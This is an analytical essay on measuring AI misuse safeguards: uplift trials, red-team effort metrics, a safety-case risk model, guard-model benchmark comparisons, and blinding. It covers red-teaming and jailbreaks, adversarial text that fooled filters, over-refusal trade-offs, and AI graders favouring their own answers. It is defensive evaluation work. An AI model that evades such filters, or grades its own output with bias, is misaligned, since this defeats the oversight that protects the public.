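Three-arm trials with people are feasible. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes one in which 101 physicians handled medical cases with conventional resources, with an AI chatbot, or with any tool they liked. The physicians did better in both arms that allowed AI. A free-choice arm would also be useful in a filter trial, since real attackers choose their own tools. The study was a crossover, meaning that each participant worked under more than one condition. This design suits physicians who see new cases each time, but it would be a poor fit for attackers, who would carry their tricks from one arm to the next.

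### Harmless tasks, and trials with ordinary users

Organisers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a harmless job that demands similar skills. This is a problem for filter trials, though not for ordinary uplift studies, because a filter that works properly should let a harmless task through. Testers in both AI arms would then get the same help, and the filter would appear to have no effect.

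One solution is to adjust the filter so that it treats the proxy subject as forbidden. Testers can then carry out the task, but the filter they test differs slightly from the one on sale. The alternative is to ask questions that the real filter is meant to block and have graders score the answers, without anyone acting on them. Anthropic's attack exercises worked this way. They tested the real filter, but they couldn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone carry out a task.

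Trials with ordinary users don't need a proxy, because the work is harmless. An evaluator could give biology students or network administrators legitimate tasks close to the forbidden area, and randomly assign them to the guarded or the unguarded system. The evaluator would then measure how many finish, how long they take and how many give up. A false alarm rate counts every wrongful block equally, but a block that makes a student spend ten seconds rewording a request matters much less than one that makes her abandon the task.

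Such a trial might not cost much. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, which gives researchers a ready comparison group. A provider could switch on a new filter for a random half of its accounts first, as long as it considers the old filter safe enough for the other half.

### Effort as an outcome

Persistent testers can eventually get past most filters, so the number of hours a tester needs before the first success is often more informative than whether the tester succeeds. But this measure is easy to analyse badly. Suppose ten testers in each arm have up to 40 hours. Eight succeed with the filter off, after 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 20 hours, and three succeed with it on, after 2, 3 and 4 hours.

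The average time to success is 8.6 hours without the filter and 3 hours with it because the filter stopped everyone except the fastest testers. Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that the filter made the attack easier. The averages leave out the seven testers who never succeeded, and so most of the evidence. Statisticians call those seven results right-censored, meaning that the true time is unknown but longer than 40 hours.

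The median works well here. The median time to success is about 9 hours without the filter and somewhere above 40 hours with it. Another option is the restricted mean, which counts 40 hours for everyone who hasn't succeeded by then. This is 14.9 hours without the filter and 28.9 with it, so the filter delays attackers by an average of 14 hours within the 40-hour limit.

The standard way to plot the share of testers who have succeeded by each point in time is a Kaplan–Meier curve, which assumes that testers who left early would have done about as well as those who stayed. That assumption is reasonable for someone who left because she moved to another city, but wrong for someone who quit because the filter kept blocking her, since discouraging people is part of what a filter does. The analysis should count testers who quit for that reason as unsuccessful for the full 40 hours.

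Hours are comparable only if every arm has the same time limit, pay, training and tools. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may get little out of a model until they have learned to use it. If only the unguarded arm took a course in prompting, the trial would partly measure the effect of the course. To balance skill with AI, organisers can train everyone before assigning them to arms, or divide each skill level evenly between the arms.

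The no-AI arm is the hardest to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. In the example with 300 testers, if a fifth of the no-AI arm secretly used an unguarded model, that arm's success rate would rise from 10% to 16%. This would match the guarded arm's rate, so the trial would fail to detect the help that gets through the filter. Paskov's experts suggest locked-down laptops, network blocks and a post-trial amnesty for participants who admit to cheating.

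### Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took most of these precautions in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved no pathogens and were designed not to form a single procedure. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

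Of the 153 participants, 76 had the internet and 77 had the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to an arm. An independent statistician made the assignments at random, using a public source of random numbers and settings registered in advance, so outsiders can check that nobody manipulated them. The two arms worked in separate spaces on study laptops, and the researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only arm, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that arm later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who scored their samples did not.

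The primary endpoint, the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance as decisive, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't show that AI was useless, because the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With rates as low as those observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

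People with AI did better on other outcomes. They completed a cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers kept the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions in the main analysis as non-completers, which protects the balance that random assignment created.

Hong and colleagues compared the internet with AI models that "did not have safety classifiers enabled", so their trial did not test a filter. They mention only classifiers, so the models' trained refusals were presumably still active. Adding a group with the filter on would have shown little, because a filter could have prevented at most four completions among 77 people. A filter trial needs a task that people often complete without the filter, or it needs to record intermediate steps, as this one did.

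Zhang, Knight and colleagues instead compared the internet with models that had their safeguards in place. On written and programming tasks in biology, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is slightly higher than the ratio of the accuracies. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and the researchers conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse.

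That conclusion is plausible, but the study had no group without safeguards, so we can't tell how much the safeguards prevented. They prevented a good deal if novices would have reached 30% without them, but nothing if novices would have reached 17%. Hong's trial can't provide the missing comparison, because its participants, tasks and measures of success were all different. Assignment was also only partly random, since ten of the participants alternated between conditions in a fixed order.

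### The example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, compare the same three situations (no AI, unguarded and guarded) without running a three-arm trial. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant keeps the risk from inexperienced lone attackers below a set threshold. The researchers, some of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, proceed as follows:

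1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system, tries to get answers. Each answer earns a score between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. The result is a curve for each person that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.
3. The developer adds the cost of account bans. During the main test, the system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account.
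4. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them into E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.
5. An uplift model converts this time into risk.

The uplift model starts from a, the expected number of attempts per year, and D, the expected damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Then:

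- risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt
- uplift = risk with the guarded system − risk with no AI

The red team's result enters through p(t). If an attacker with the unguarded model makes Q useful requests per unit of time, r requests take r/Q. With the guarded system they take r/Q + E(r), and the model assumes that the attacker then has the same chance of success as before:

- p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

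For example, suppose that an attacker makes 10 requests a week and that getting 100 requests past the safeguards takes an extra 15 weeks. The attacker then gets as much done in 25 weeks with the guarded system as in 10 weeks with the unguarded one. Suppose also that the chance of success is 1% after 10 unguarded weeks, 4% after 25 unguarded weeks and 0.5% after 25 weeks without AI. If 20 people a year each spend 25 weeks trying, the expected number of successes is 0.1 without AI, 0.8 with the unguarded system and 0.2 with the guarded one. The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.7 successes a year to 0.1.

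The red team supplies only E(r). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time attackers will invest and their chances of success without AI. Tests of what the model can do help them estimate the chances of success with an unguarded model and the rate of requests. Some of these estimates can only be rough, and the result is proportional to the number of attempts and the damage. A randomised trial could replace some of the guesswork about success rates, at least for a proxy task.

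Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its six assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values for the parameters. If the values are too cautious, the evaluation will raise needless alarms. They also concede that the approach works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or that unfold within days. The AI Security Institute presents the approach as one of several possible paths.

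One assumption in the formula is that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unguarded AI, spend longer on them, and never switch to other sources such as a library. With a strict enough filter, the formula can therefore give users of the guarded AI a lower chance of success than people with no AI, which would make the uplift negative. A simple fix is to use the no-AI chance as the minimum for the guarded group.

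Attackers also share what they find, so if one person publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls to almost nothing for everybody, however long the average tester needed. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example values, the risk crossed the threshold about three months after such a jailbreak appeared, which would leave enough time for the fix.

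### Objections and replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. The UK's AISI calls human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful an AI is, but also time-consuming and expensive. Many have been tiny. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants. AISI's cheaper substitute is to have a model write long instructions for a scientific task and score them automatically against an expert's guidance. This could measure how useful a filter's permitted answers are, but not how people react when it blocks them. It might be better to add a control group to the attack exercises that companies already pay for. If a company randomly gave a tenth of its vetted attackers the unfiltered system, they would probably succeed quickly, so the control group wouldn't take many hours.

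Real attackers don't volunteer for trials, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people who are better at evading safeguards than the attackers they represent, paying them a bonus for success and making sure that they own no shares in the developer. They would also drop contractors who do poorly. Dropping them makes sense for a red team meant to represent the worst case, but it would ruin the comparison in a randomised trial. Fifty experts working for a week may also miss weaknesses that thousands of patient amateurs would find in a year.

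Proxy tasks may be too unlike real attacks. An expert planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that if the task isn't realistic, nobody should care about the result. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on others. The suggested remedies are to create shared libraries of tasks and to ask specialists, before the trial starts, what they could conclude about the real world from each possible result. These steps help, but proxy tasks would still differ from real attacks.

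Results also go out of date quickly. Hong's participants used models from mid-2025, and repeating the trial with newer ones would mean recruiting new people. The system can also change during a trial. One expert noticed many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. Paskov and colleagues note that the comparison may still be valid if a change affects everyone equally, but a filter update affects only the guarded arm. The evaluator therefore needs the provider to freeze both the model and the filter, and should report the result as applying to those versions. The baseline run on fixed prompts is cheap enough to repeat after every update, and a large change in its results would be a good reason to pay for a new trial.

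*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators aren't waiting for a single yes-or-no answer. But whether to release a model behind a filter is often a yes-or-no decision, and a description of eight people's behaviour can't show how much difference the filter made. A good trial can still record what testers did each time the filter blocked them, which would help explain why it delayed some of them for weeks and others for minutes.

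## Comparing the filter with alternatives

Comparing a filter with an unguarded system shows whether it is better than nothing. That doesn't justify choosing it, because several other measures may also be better than nothing, and some cost less. Suppose that the evaluator in the fictional baseline test also tries four alternatives to the filter:

| System | Harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests | Refusals per 1,000 harmless requests |
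|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 20 |
| The filter | 20 | 32 |
| Keyword list | 41 | 38 |
| General model prompted with a policy | 18 | 31 |
| Rival filter | 16 | 47 |
| Stricter refusals by the model itself | 24 | 24 |

The prompted general model does slightly better than the filter on both measures. Making the original model stricter removes almost as many harmful answers as the filter does and adds 4 refusals, whereas the filter adds 12. The filter would have to be cheaper or faster than these alternatives to be worth buying. The rival filter is harder to judge, because it stops more harm but also refuses more harmless requests.

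### Which alternatives to test

A keyword list takes almost no resources to build and run, and it also helps check the test itself. If a sophisticated filter barely beats a list of a few hundred words, either the filter is poor or the harmful items are so explicit that any method would catch them.

Comparing the filter with a prompted general model shows whether the developer's specialised training adds anything. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) compared 13 models on 40 datasets and found that a general model of similar size, not trained for filtering, was competitive with the dedicated filters. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about large general models for requests that included images, audio or video.

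The rival filters should be ones that the buyer could actually use, in their current versions. Beating a competitor's old release proves little.

The alternative that people most easily forget is making the model itself refuse more requests. This may take only a paragraph of extra instructions on which subjects to decline. For a fair comparison, the evaluator adjusts these instructions until the model alone refuses as many harmless requests as the model with the filter does, then counts the harmful answers from each.

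None of the published comparisons discussed below includes this option or a keyword list. They all run classifiers on labelled items with no model attached, so they test the classification claim but not the system claim.

### Matching false alarm rates

Any filter that produces a score can miss less by blocking more, so comparing two filters at their default thresholds is partly a comparison of their developers' preferences. Suppose that filter A misses 10% of harmful items at its default setting and filter B misses 20%. A looks better, but it blocks 5% of harmless items and B blocks only 1%. The evaluator therefore moves both thresholds and compares the miss rates at the same false alarm rate:

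| False alarm rate | A's miss rate | B's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% | 60% |
| 1% | 35% | 20% (default) |
| 5% | 10% (default) | 6% |

When the filters' false alarm rates are matched at 1% or 5%, their ranking reverses and B is better, but at 0.1% B is worse again. The most useful comparison is therefore at the false alarm rate the buyer could tolerate, which may be well below 1% if harmful requests are rare.

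The procedure is simple:

1. Collect harmless requests that resemble the buyer's traffic, and split them into two sets.
2. Run every filter on the first set, and choose each threshold so that the filter blocks the target share.
3. Freeze the thresholds and check the false alarm rates on the second set.
4. Run every filter on the same harmful items and compare the miss rates.

Measuring how often a filter blocks harmless requests takes a large sample of them. If a filter blocks 10 of 1,000, it meets a 1% target, but its true rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000 requests and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

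Some commercial services return a verdict without a score. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites those from Microsoft and Amazon as its reason for avoiding measures that need scores. An evaluator can still measure such a service's false alarm rate and set adjustable filters to match it. If neither filter is adjustable, one may still be better on both error rates. Otherwise the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

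### Different definitions of harm

A filter can also do badly because its developer and the evaluator disagree about what counts as harmful. Poly-Guard, also named GuardSet-X, illustrates this. Kang and colleagues used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies in eight domains, including finance, law and education. Models with few safeguards then wrote examples that broke each rule and similar examples that obeyed it. The researchers tested 19 filters on the resulting set of more than 100,000 items. Virtue AI, an AI security company, was among the funders.

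On the finance items, the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% of the harmful examples, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and one of OpenAI's two moderation services caught none. Moderation services of this kind mostly screen for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and a request for help with insider trading may contain none of these. The result matters a lot to a bank but hardly at all to the operator of a children's game, who could still find these services useful.

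A very low score may also mean that the filter was set up incorrectly. On social media messages, the first version of a filter called MDJudge had an F1 of 0.02 and the second had 0.74. The filter may have improved, or the first version may have been given its text in the wrong format. A sensible precaution is to run each filter on a few blatant examples that its developer claims it catches before starting the real test.

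Filters that perform similarly on ordinary items can perform very differently under attack. On the finance items, WildGuard caught 77% of the harmful examples and the larger Granite Guardian caught 74%. Their F1 scores imply false alarm rates of about 1% and 0.5%, so this is close to a matched comparison. Kang and colleagues then took harmful items that five leading filters had all caught and added text designed to mislead the filters. WildGuard missed 3.6% of the altered finance items, while Granite Guardian missed 84.2%. This gap is too large to ignore, though it may partly depend on which models the researchers used to refine the attacks.

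### GuardBench and IBM's use of its ranking

Bassani and Sanchez work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does not sell filters. They considered more than 100 public datasets and kept 35. They excluded datasets whose labels came from automated tools. They added translations of the prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and a new set of safe and unsafe answers to harmful questions. The original datasets classified harm in different ways, so Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to safe or unsafe.

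IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that Granite Guardian models held "six of the top 10 spots" on a new public leaderboard of safety filters. The best of them scored 86%, while filters from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. IBM called the leaderboard the first third-party measure of such filters and presented the result as further confirmation of its own tests.

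This is better evidence than a score from IBM's own benchmark. But the six places went to different sizes and versions of one product, so they are less impressive than they sound. Because 61% of the translated prompts are unsafe, a filter that blocked every prompt would get an F1 score of 0.76, about the same as the lowest rival score IBM quoted. IBM's announcement gives neither false alarm rates nor the prompted general model's results from the original study.

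Most of the items were also public long before the leaderboard existed. An IBM researcher said the team hadn't tested its filters on these benchmarks, but any developer could have trained on some of the datasets without knowing they would later be used in a test. Keeping the test items secret would remove this doubt.

### General models and dedicated filters on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) dealt with overlapping training data more openly. Hu took about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public datasets and gave the same items to six open general models and four dedicated filters. One dataset concerned the morality of everyday actions, which safety filters don't cover, so he left it out when comparing the two groups. The figures below are averages over the other six.

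| System | Type | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | general | 82% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | general | 11% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | general | 20% | 9% |
| Mean of all six general models | general | 33% | 18% |
| WildGuard | dedicated | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis | dedicated | 19% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | dedicated | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma | dedicated | 4% | 50% |

Hu concludes that dedicated filters raise fewer false alarms than general models but that several miss more harm outside the categories they cover. The first conclusion depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything. Without it, the general models' mean false alarm rate falls from 33% to 23%. A buyer would also choose the best general model rather than an average one. Qwen2.5-32B raised about as many false alarms as Aegis and missed about half as many harmful items, although Hu treats the Qwen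 results as only indicative because he ran the model at mixed numerical precision.

WildGuard looks like the best dedicated filter, but the WildGuard dataset was one of the six, and the filter's developers had trained it on overlapping data. Aegis had the same advantage on its own dataset. Hu marks both cases and reports them separately. If the averages include WildGuard's own dataset, and the filter made no errors there, its rates on the other five would be 16% for false alarms and 13% for misses. In this worst case, WildGuard would no longer be clearly better than Qwen2.5-32B, a general model that nobody had trained as a filter, which has rates of 21% and 8% on those five.

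These marks cover only the overlap that developers have documented. A filter can also have an advantage if its training examples came from the same collection as the test items, even if it wasn't trained on any of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained three of the filters in their comparison on one part of their benchmark and tested them on another. No item appeared in both parts, but these three filters, unlike the outside ones, could learn how the researchers label borderline cases.

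A prompted general model's results depend on the prompt. Hu asked each model to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. When he swapped the letters, Gemma-2-9B's false alarm rate on the WildGuard items fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. Rewording the instructions had a smaller effect. An evaluator could therefore accidentally make a general model look too strict or too lax. Evaluators can reduce this risk by trying several prompts on items outside the test and using the best one in the test. This is fair to the filters, since their developers have presumably tuned them just as carefully.

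Hu didn't match the false alarm rates, so Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma may simply have stricter standards for flagging than WildGuard. But he published every decision and nearly all the confidence scores, so anyone can match the rates without running the models again.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison made with NVIDIA

How an evaluator sets up rival filters deserves particular attention when a competitor is involved in the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* "in partnership with NVIDIA", the chip company. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, according to its standard practice, but doesn't disclose whether NVIDIA paid for the work, helped choose the datasets or saw the results before publication.

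The comparison ranked NVIDIA products, including Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, Nemotron 3 Content Safety and several variants of Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. As with any sponsored test, readers need to know the terms of the partnership to judge the risk that NVIDIA influenced the ranking, though the inclusion of its products doesn't show that it did.

The filters classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The headline figure was the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so a prompt from the smallest dataset counted roughly 11 times as much as one from the largest. WildGuard's developer published one of the datasets, WildGuardTest, and the article has no note about possible overlap with WildGuard's training data.

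Artificial Analysis ran NVIDIA's filters with NVIDIA's own templates and prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma take a policy written by the customer, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. OpenAI's filter received definitions, exemptions and six worked examples, while IBM's received one paragraph of criteria. The policy for ShieldGemma covered more kinds of harm than the four that Google advertises. OpenAI's general gpt-oss models, which were prompted to act as filters for comparison, received a short instruction that did not define harm. If any of these OpenAI, IBM or Google models did poorly, the wording it was given may have been the cause.

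Artificial Analysis published every prompt and used each one unchanged on all three datasets. A rival that considers its policy unfair can therefore write a better one and repeat the test. Inviting every filter developer to submit a configuration beforehand, under the same rules, would be even fairer.

The comparison also measured delay, which academic benchmarks tend to neglect. Artificial Analysis timed most filters on similar hardware with 450 prompts each. It could test OpenAI's moderation service only through OpenAI's servers, so that time isn't directly comparable with the others. A filter adds time and expense to every request, and one that screens answers may have to hold back text until it reaches a verdict. Without a time limit, a very large general model that reasons at length could score highest on accuracy even though it would be too slow for any chatbot to use. A buyer can avoid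 this problem by setting limits on delay and cost first, then comparing only the filters that meet them.

### Is recall the critical metric?

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranked 14 filters by recall, the share of harmful items that a filter catches. It argues that recall is the critical metric because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. The test combined four public datasets into 79,331 items, 55% of them unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first with a recall of 83.97%, and some much larger filters caught only a quarter to a third of the harmful items.

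The ranking omits false alarm rates, but we can calculate them from the precision figures:

| Filter | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking everything | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen Guard, as ranked | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen Guard, alternative setting | 47% | 7% |

A control that blocks every input would rank first by recall, and its F1 of 0.71 on this test would be higher than that of eight of the 14 filters.

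Qwen Guard's first place also depended on how the researchers counted its three verdicts, which are safe, unsafe and controversial. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard would have come tenth. Yet the results for this alternative setting, in the last row, are the better reason to choose Qwen Guard. At that setting, it catches nearly twice as much harm as gpt-oss-safeguard with about the same false alarm rate, and it beats Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma on both measures. Whether it also beats Nemotron is unclear, because neither Qwen Guard setting has a false alarm rate near Nemotron's 31%.

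Some of the low scores may reflect the test set-up. GuardReasoner's developers trained it to reason before giving a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that asked for one word. They also excluded outputs without a usable verdict. They report a recall of 51% for this filter, which implies that it missed 49% of the harmful items counted, but also that it missed only 39% of all harmful items. The difference makes sense if about a fifth of the harmful items produced no usable verdict. A deployed system would have to block or allow those items, so excluding them makes the results harder to interpret.

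The false alarm rates in the table are probably higher than a real service would see. Every safe item came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that an automated tool had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues set the limit for "safe" at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about four fifths of the safe items scored above 0.3, so most were borderline. But Qwen Guard still flagged about a quarter of the items that scored 0.3 or less, compared with 9% for Nemotron. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded this dataset because of its automated labels.

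When the researchers raised the limit from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92% and its precision fell from 97% to 34%, although the filter's verdicts stayed the same. Qwen Guard still had the highest recall at every limit they tried, but the 84% figure depends on the limit they chose.

To weigh misses against false alarms, Hu offers a simple formula:

- cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

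Here π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raises Qwen Guard's false alarm rate by about 39 percentage points and lowers its miss rate by 37. The change is worthwhile if:

- λ > (1 − π) / π × 39 / 37

Whether to put recall first depends on how common harmful items are and on λ, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In a dataset where 55% of items are harmful, λ needs to be only about 0.9 to justify the change, so the choice seems obvious. If 1% of items are harmful, λ has to exceed about 100. With 100 harmful requests in a million, it has to exceed 10,000, because putting recall first would stop 37 more harmful requests but block about 390,000 more harmless ones. Even if the extra false alarms were ten times rarer in real traffic, λ would still have to be about 1,000.

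Such a high value of λ could be justified for some harms. A provider might reasonably accept thousands of wrongful refusals to prevent one answer that helps someone build a biological weapon. But Harsh and colleagues removed the items about weapons, terrorism and cybercrime. The categories they kept include profanity and harassment, for which such a high value is hard to defend.

High recall is also a sensible goal when a false alarm does little harm, as in the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage system. That stage can acceptably raise far more false alarms than a filter whose verdict is final, as long as the second stage can handle the volume.

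Harsh and colleagues are right that high precision can't make up for missing three quarters of the harmful items, but a better ranking would compare filters' recall at a stated false alarm rate. Their method rewards developers for blocking more, and customers may switch off a filter that blocks too much.

Hu's formula also shows why "no filter" should remain in the comparison. He finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the general models when no more than 5% of items are harmful, unless misses are much worse than false alarms. But with the error rates in the earlier table, 5% harmful items and equally bad errors, its expected loss is 0.13, compared with 0.05 for blocking nothing. OLMo becomes worth using only when a miss is at least about four times as bad as a false alarm.

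## Blinding the people and the system under test

A grader who knows that an answer came from the guarded system may give it the benefit of the doubt, even with no wish to cheat. Blinding means keeping someone in a test from knowing something that could bias what they do. In a filter test, it can apply to three groups of people and to the system itself:

| Who | What to hide | What may happen otherwise |
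|---|---|---|
| Testers | which arm they face | They try harder, or give up sooner, in one arm |
| Graders | which arm or product an answer came from | They judge one side more leniently |
| Analysts | which label means "filter on" | They settle doubtful cases in favour of the result they expect |
| The tested system | that this is a test | It behaves more cautiously than in ordinary use |

An evaluation report is clearer if it states who was blind and to what, because the term "double-blind" doesn't show which of these rows applied. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes the term as ambiguous even in medicine. Some AI evaluators also use it for secure hardware that hides the test questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

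Analysts are the easiest group to blind. Someone else renames the arms A and B, and the analyst decides what to exclude and how to count unclear verdicts before learning which is which. These decisions can matter a lot. In Harsh's ranking, counting "controversial" verdicts differently moved one filter from first place to tenth. But the arm with more refusals is usually the one with the filter, so renaming the arms isn't enough to hide which is which. A better method is to randomly shuffle the labels across the data while the analyst writes and tests the code, then restore the true labels once the rules are final.

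### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on graders comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with usable data. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). They recorded fewer treatment failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, with a gap of 35% among treated patients and 18% among controls.

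Very few judgements caused this bias. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed it. The same could easily happen in a filter test, where harmful answers are rare. In the fictional baseline test, the filter cut harmful answers from 50 to 20 per 1,000 requests, a relative effect of 60%. If a lenient grader excused 10 of those 20, the effect would rise to 80%, but the grader would still agree with a blinded one on 99% of the guarded system's responses. High agreement between graders is therefore poor evidence that they are unbiased.

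In clinical trials with outcomes measured on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68% on average, according to *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013). The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 14% to 230%.

Moustgaard and colleagues found no such effect. They compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For blinding of assessors, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference and a lower value means unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit. The result didn't clearly depend on how subjective the outcome was. They suggest that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that their method may have missed its effect, and they recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard.

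Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which may differ in much more than blinding. Their 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 1.18, so it doesn't exclude a moderate bias. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of the question. Comparisons within trials gave a ratio of 0.86, or a 14% exaggeration, while comparisons between trials, adjusted for other differences, gave 1.04. But the adjusted figure rests on a single study, which appears to be Moustgaard's, so it adds no independent support for their result.

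I find the comparisons within trials more convincing, because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcomes. But these trials are few and unusual, and the true bias may well be smaller than 36%. Blinding assessors in filter tests is still a fairly easy choice, because whether an answer gives meaningful help with a weapon is a subjective judgement, and removing the arm's name from a text file takes almost no work.

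The evidence on blinding patients is also mixed. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated the effects they reported by 0.56 standard deviations. Control patients who knew their group also dropped out more often. The estimate for patients in Moustgaard's data was too imprecise to settle the question. Testers differ from patients, but dropout is still a concern because a tester who knows the filter is on may decide early that the job is hopeless.

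### AI models as graders

A filter test can produce thousands of answers, so evaluators often use AI models to grade them. An AI grader may favour answers from its own model, even if evaluators hide the models' names.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each one. The researchers hid the names, shuffled the order and told the models not to guess who had written what. For each answer, they calculated:

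- rank bias = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote it

Because every model ranks the same answer, a model gets no credit here just for writing good answers. The average bias was 1.22 places out of eight, and all eight models favoured their own work. Supplying a list of grading criteria didn't remove the bias, and revealing the names reduced it by only about 0.09 places.

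*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same models then scored the selections. The models no longer preferred their own selections once the researchers hid which model had made each one, controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and left out two graders that mostly used only two adjacent scores. However, calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's clearly raised its score, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

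The two studies are compatible because Chae's selections consisted of sentences that people had written in advance, with none of the model's own phrasing, while Ansari's answers contained both the model's style and its medical opinions. A model that rates a treatment as correct will naturally favor an answer recommending it. Recognition may also contribute, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when a grader correctly identified an answer as its own. Researchers dispute how much of the reported bias is real, and Chae and colleagues cite work that attributes almost 90% of it to graders' difficulty in judging quality.

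Product names can also bias AI graders. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's answers had a preference score of 60% under their true label and about 18% when labelled as Gemini's. An evaluator comparing rival filters should hide product names from both AI and human graders.

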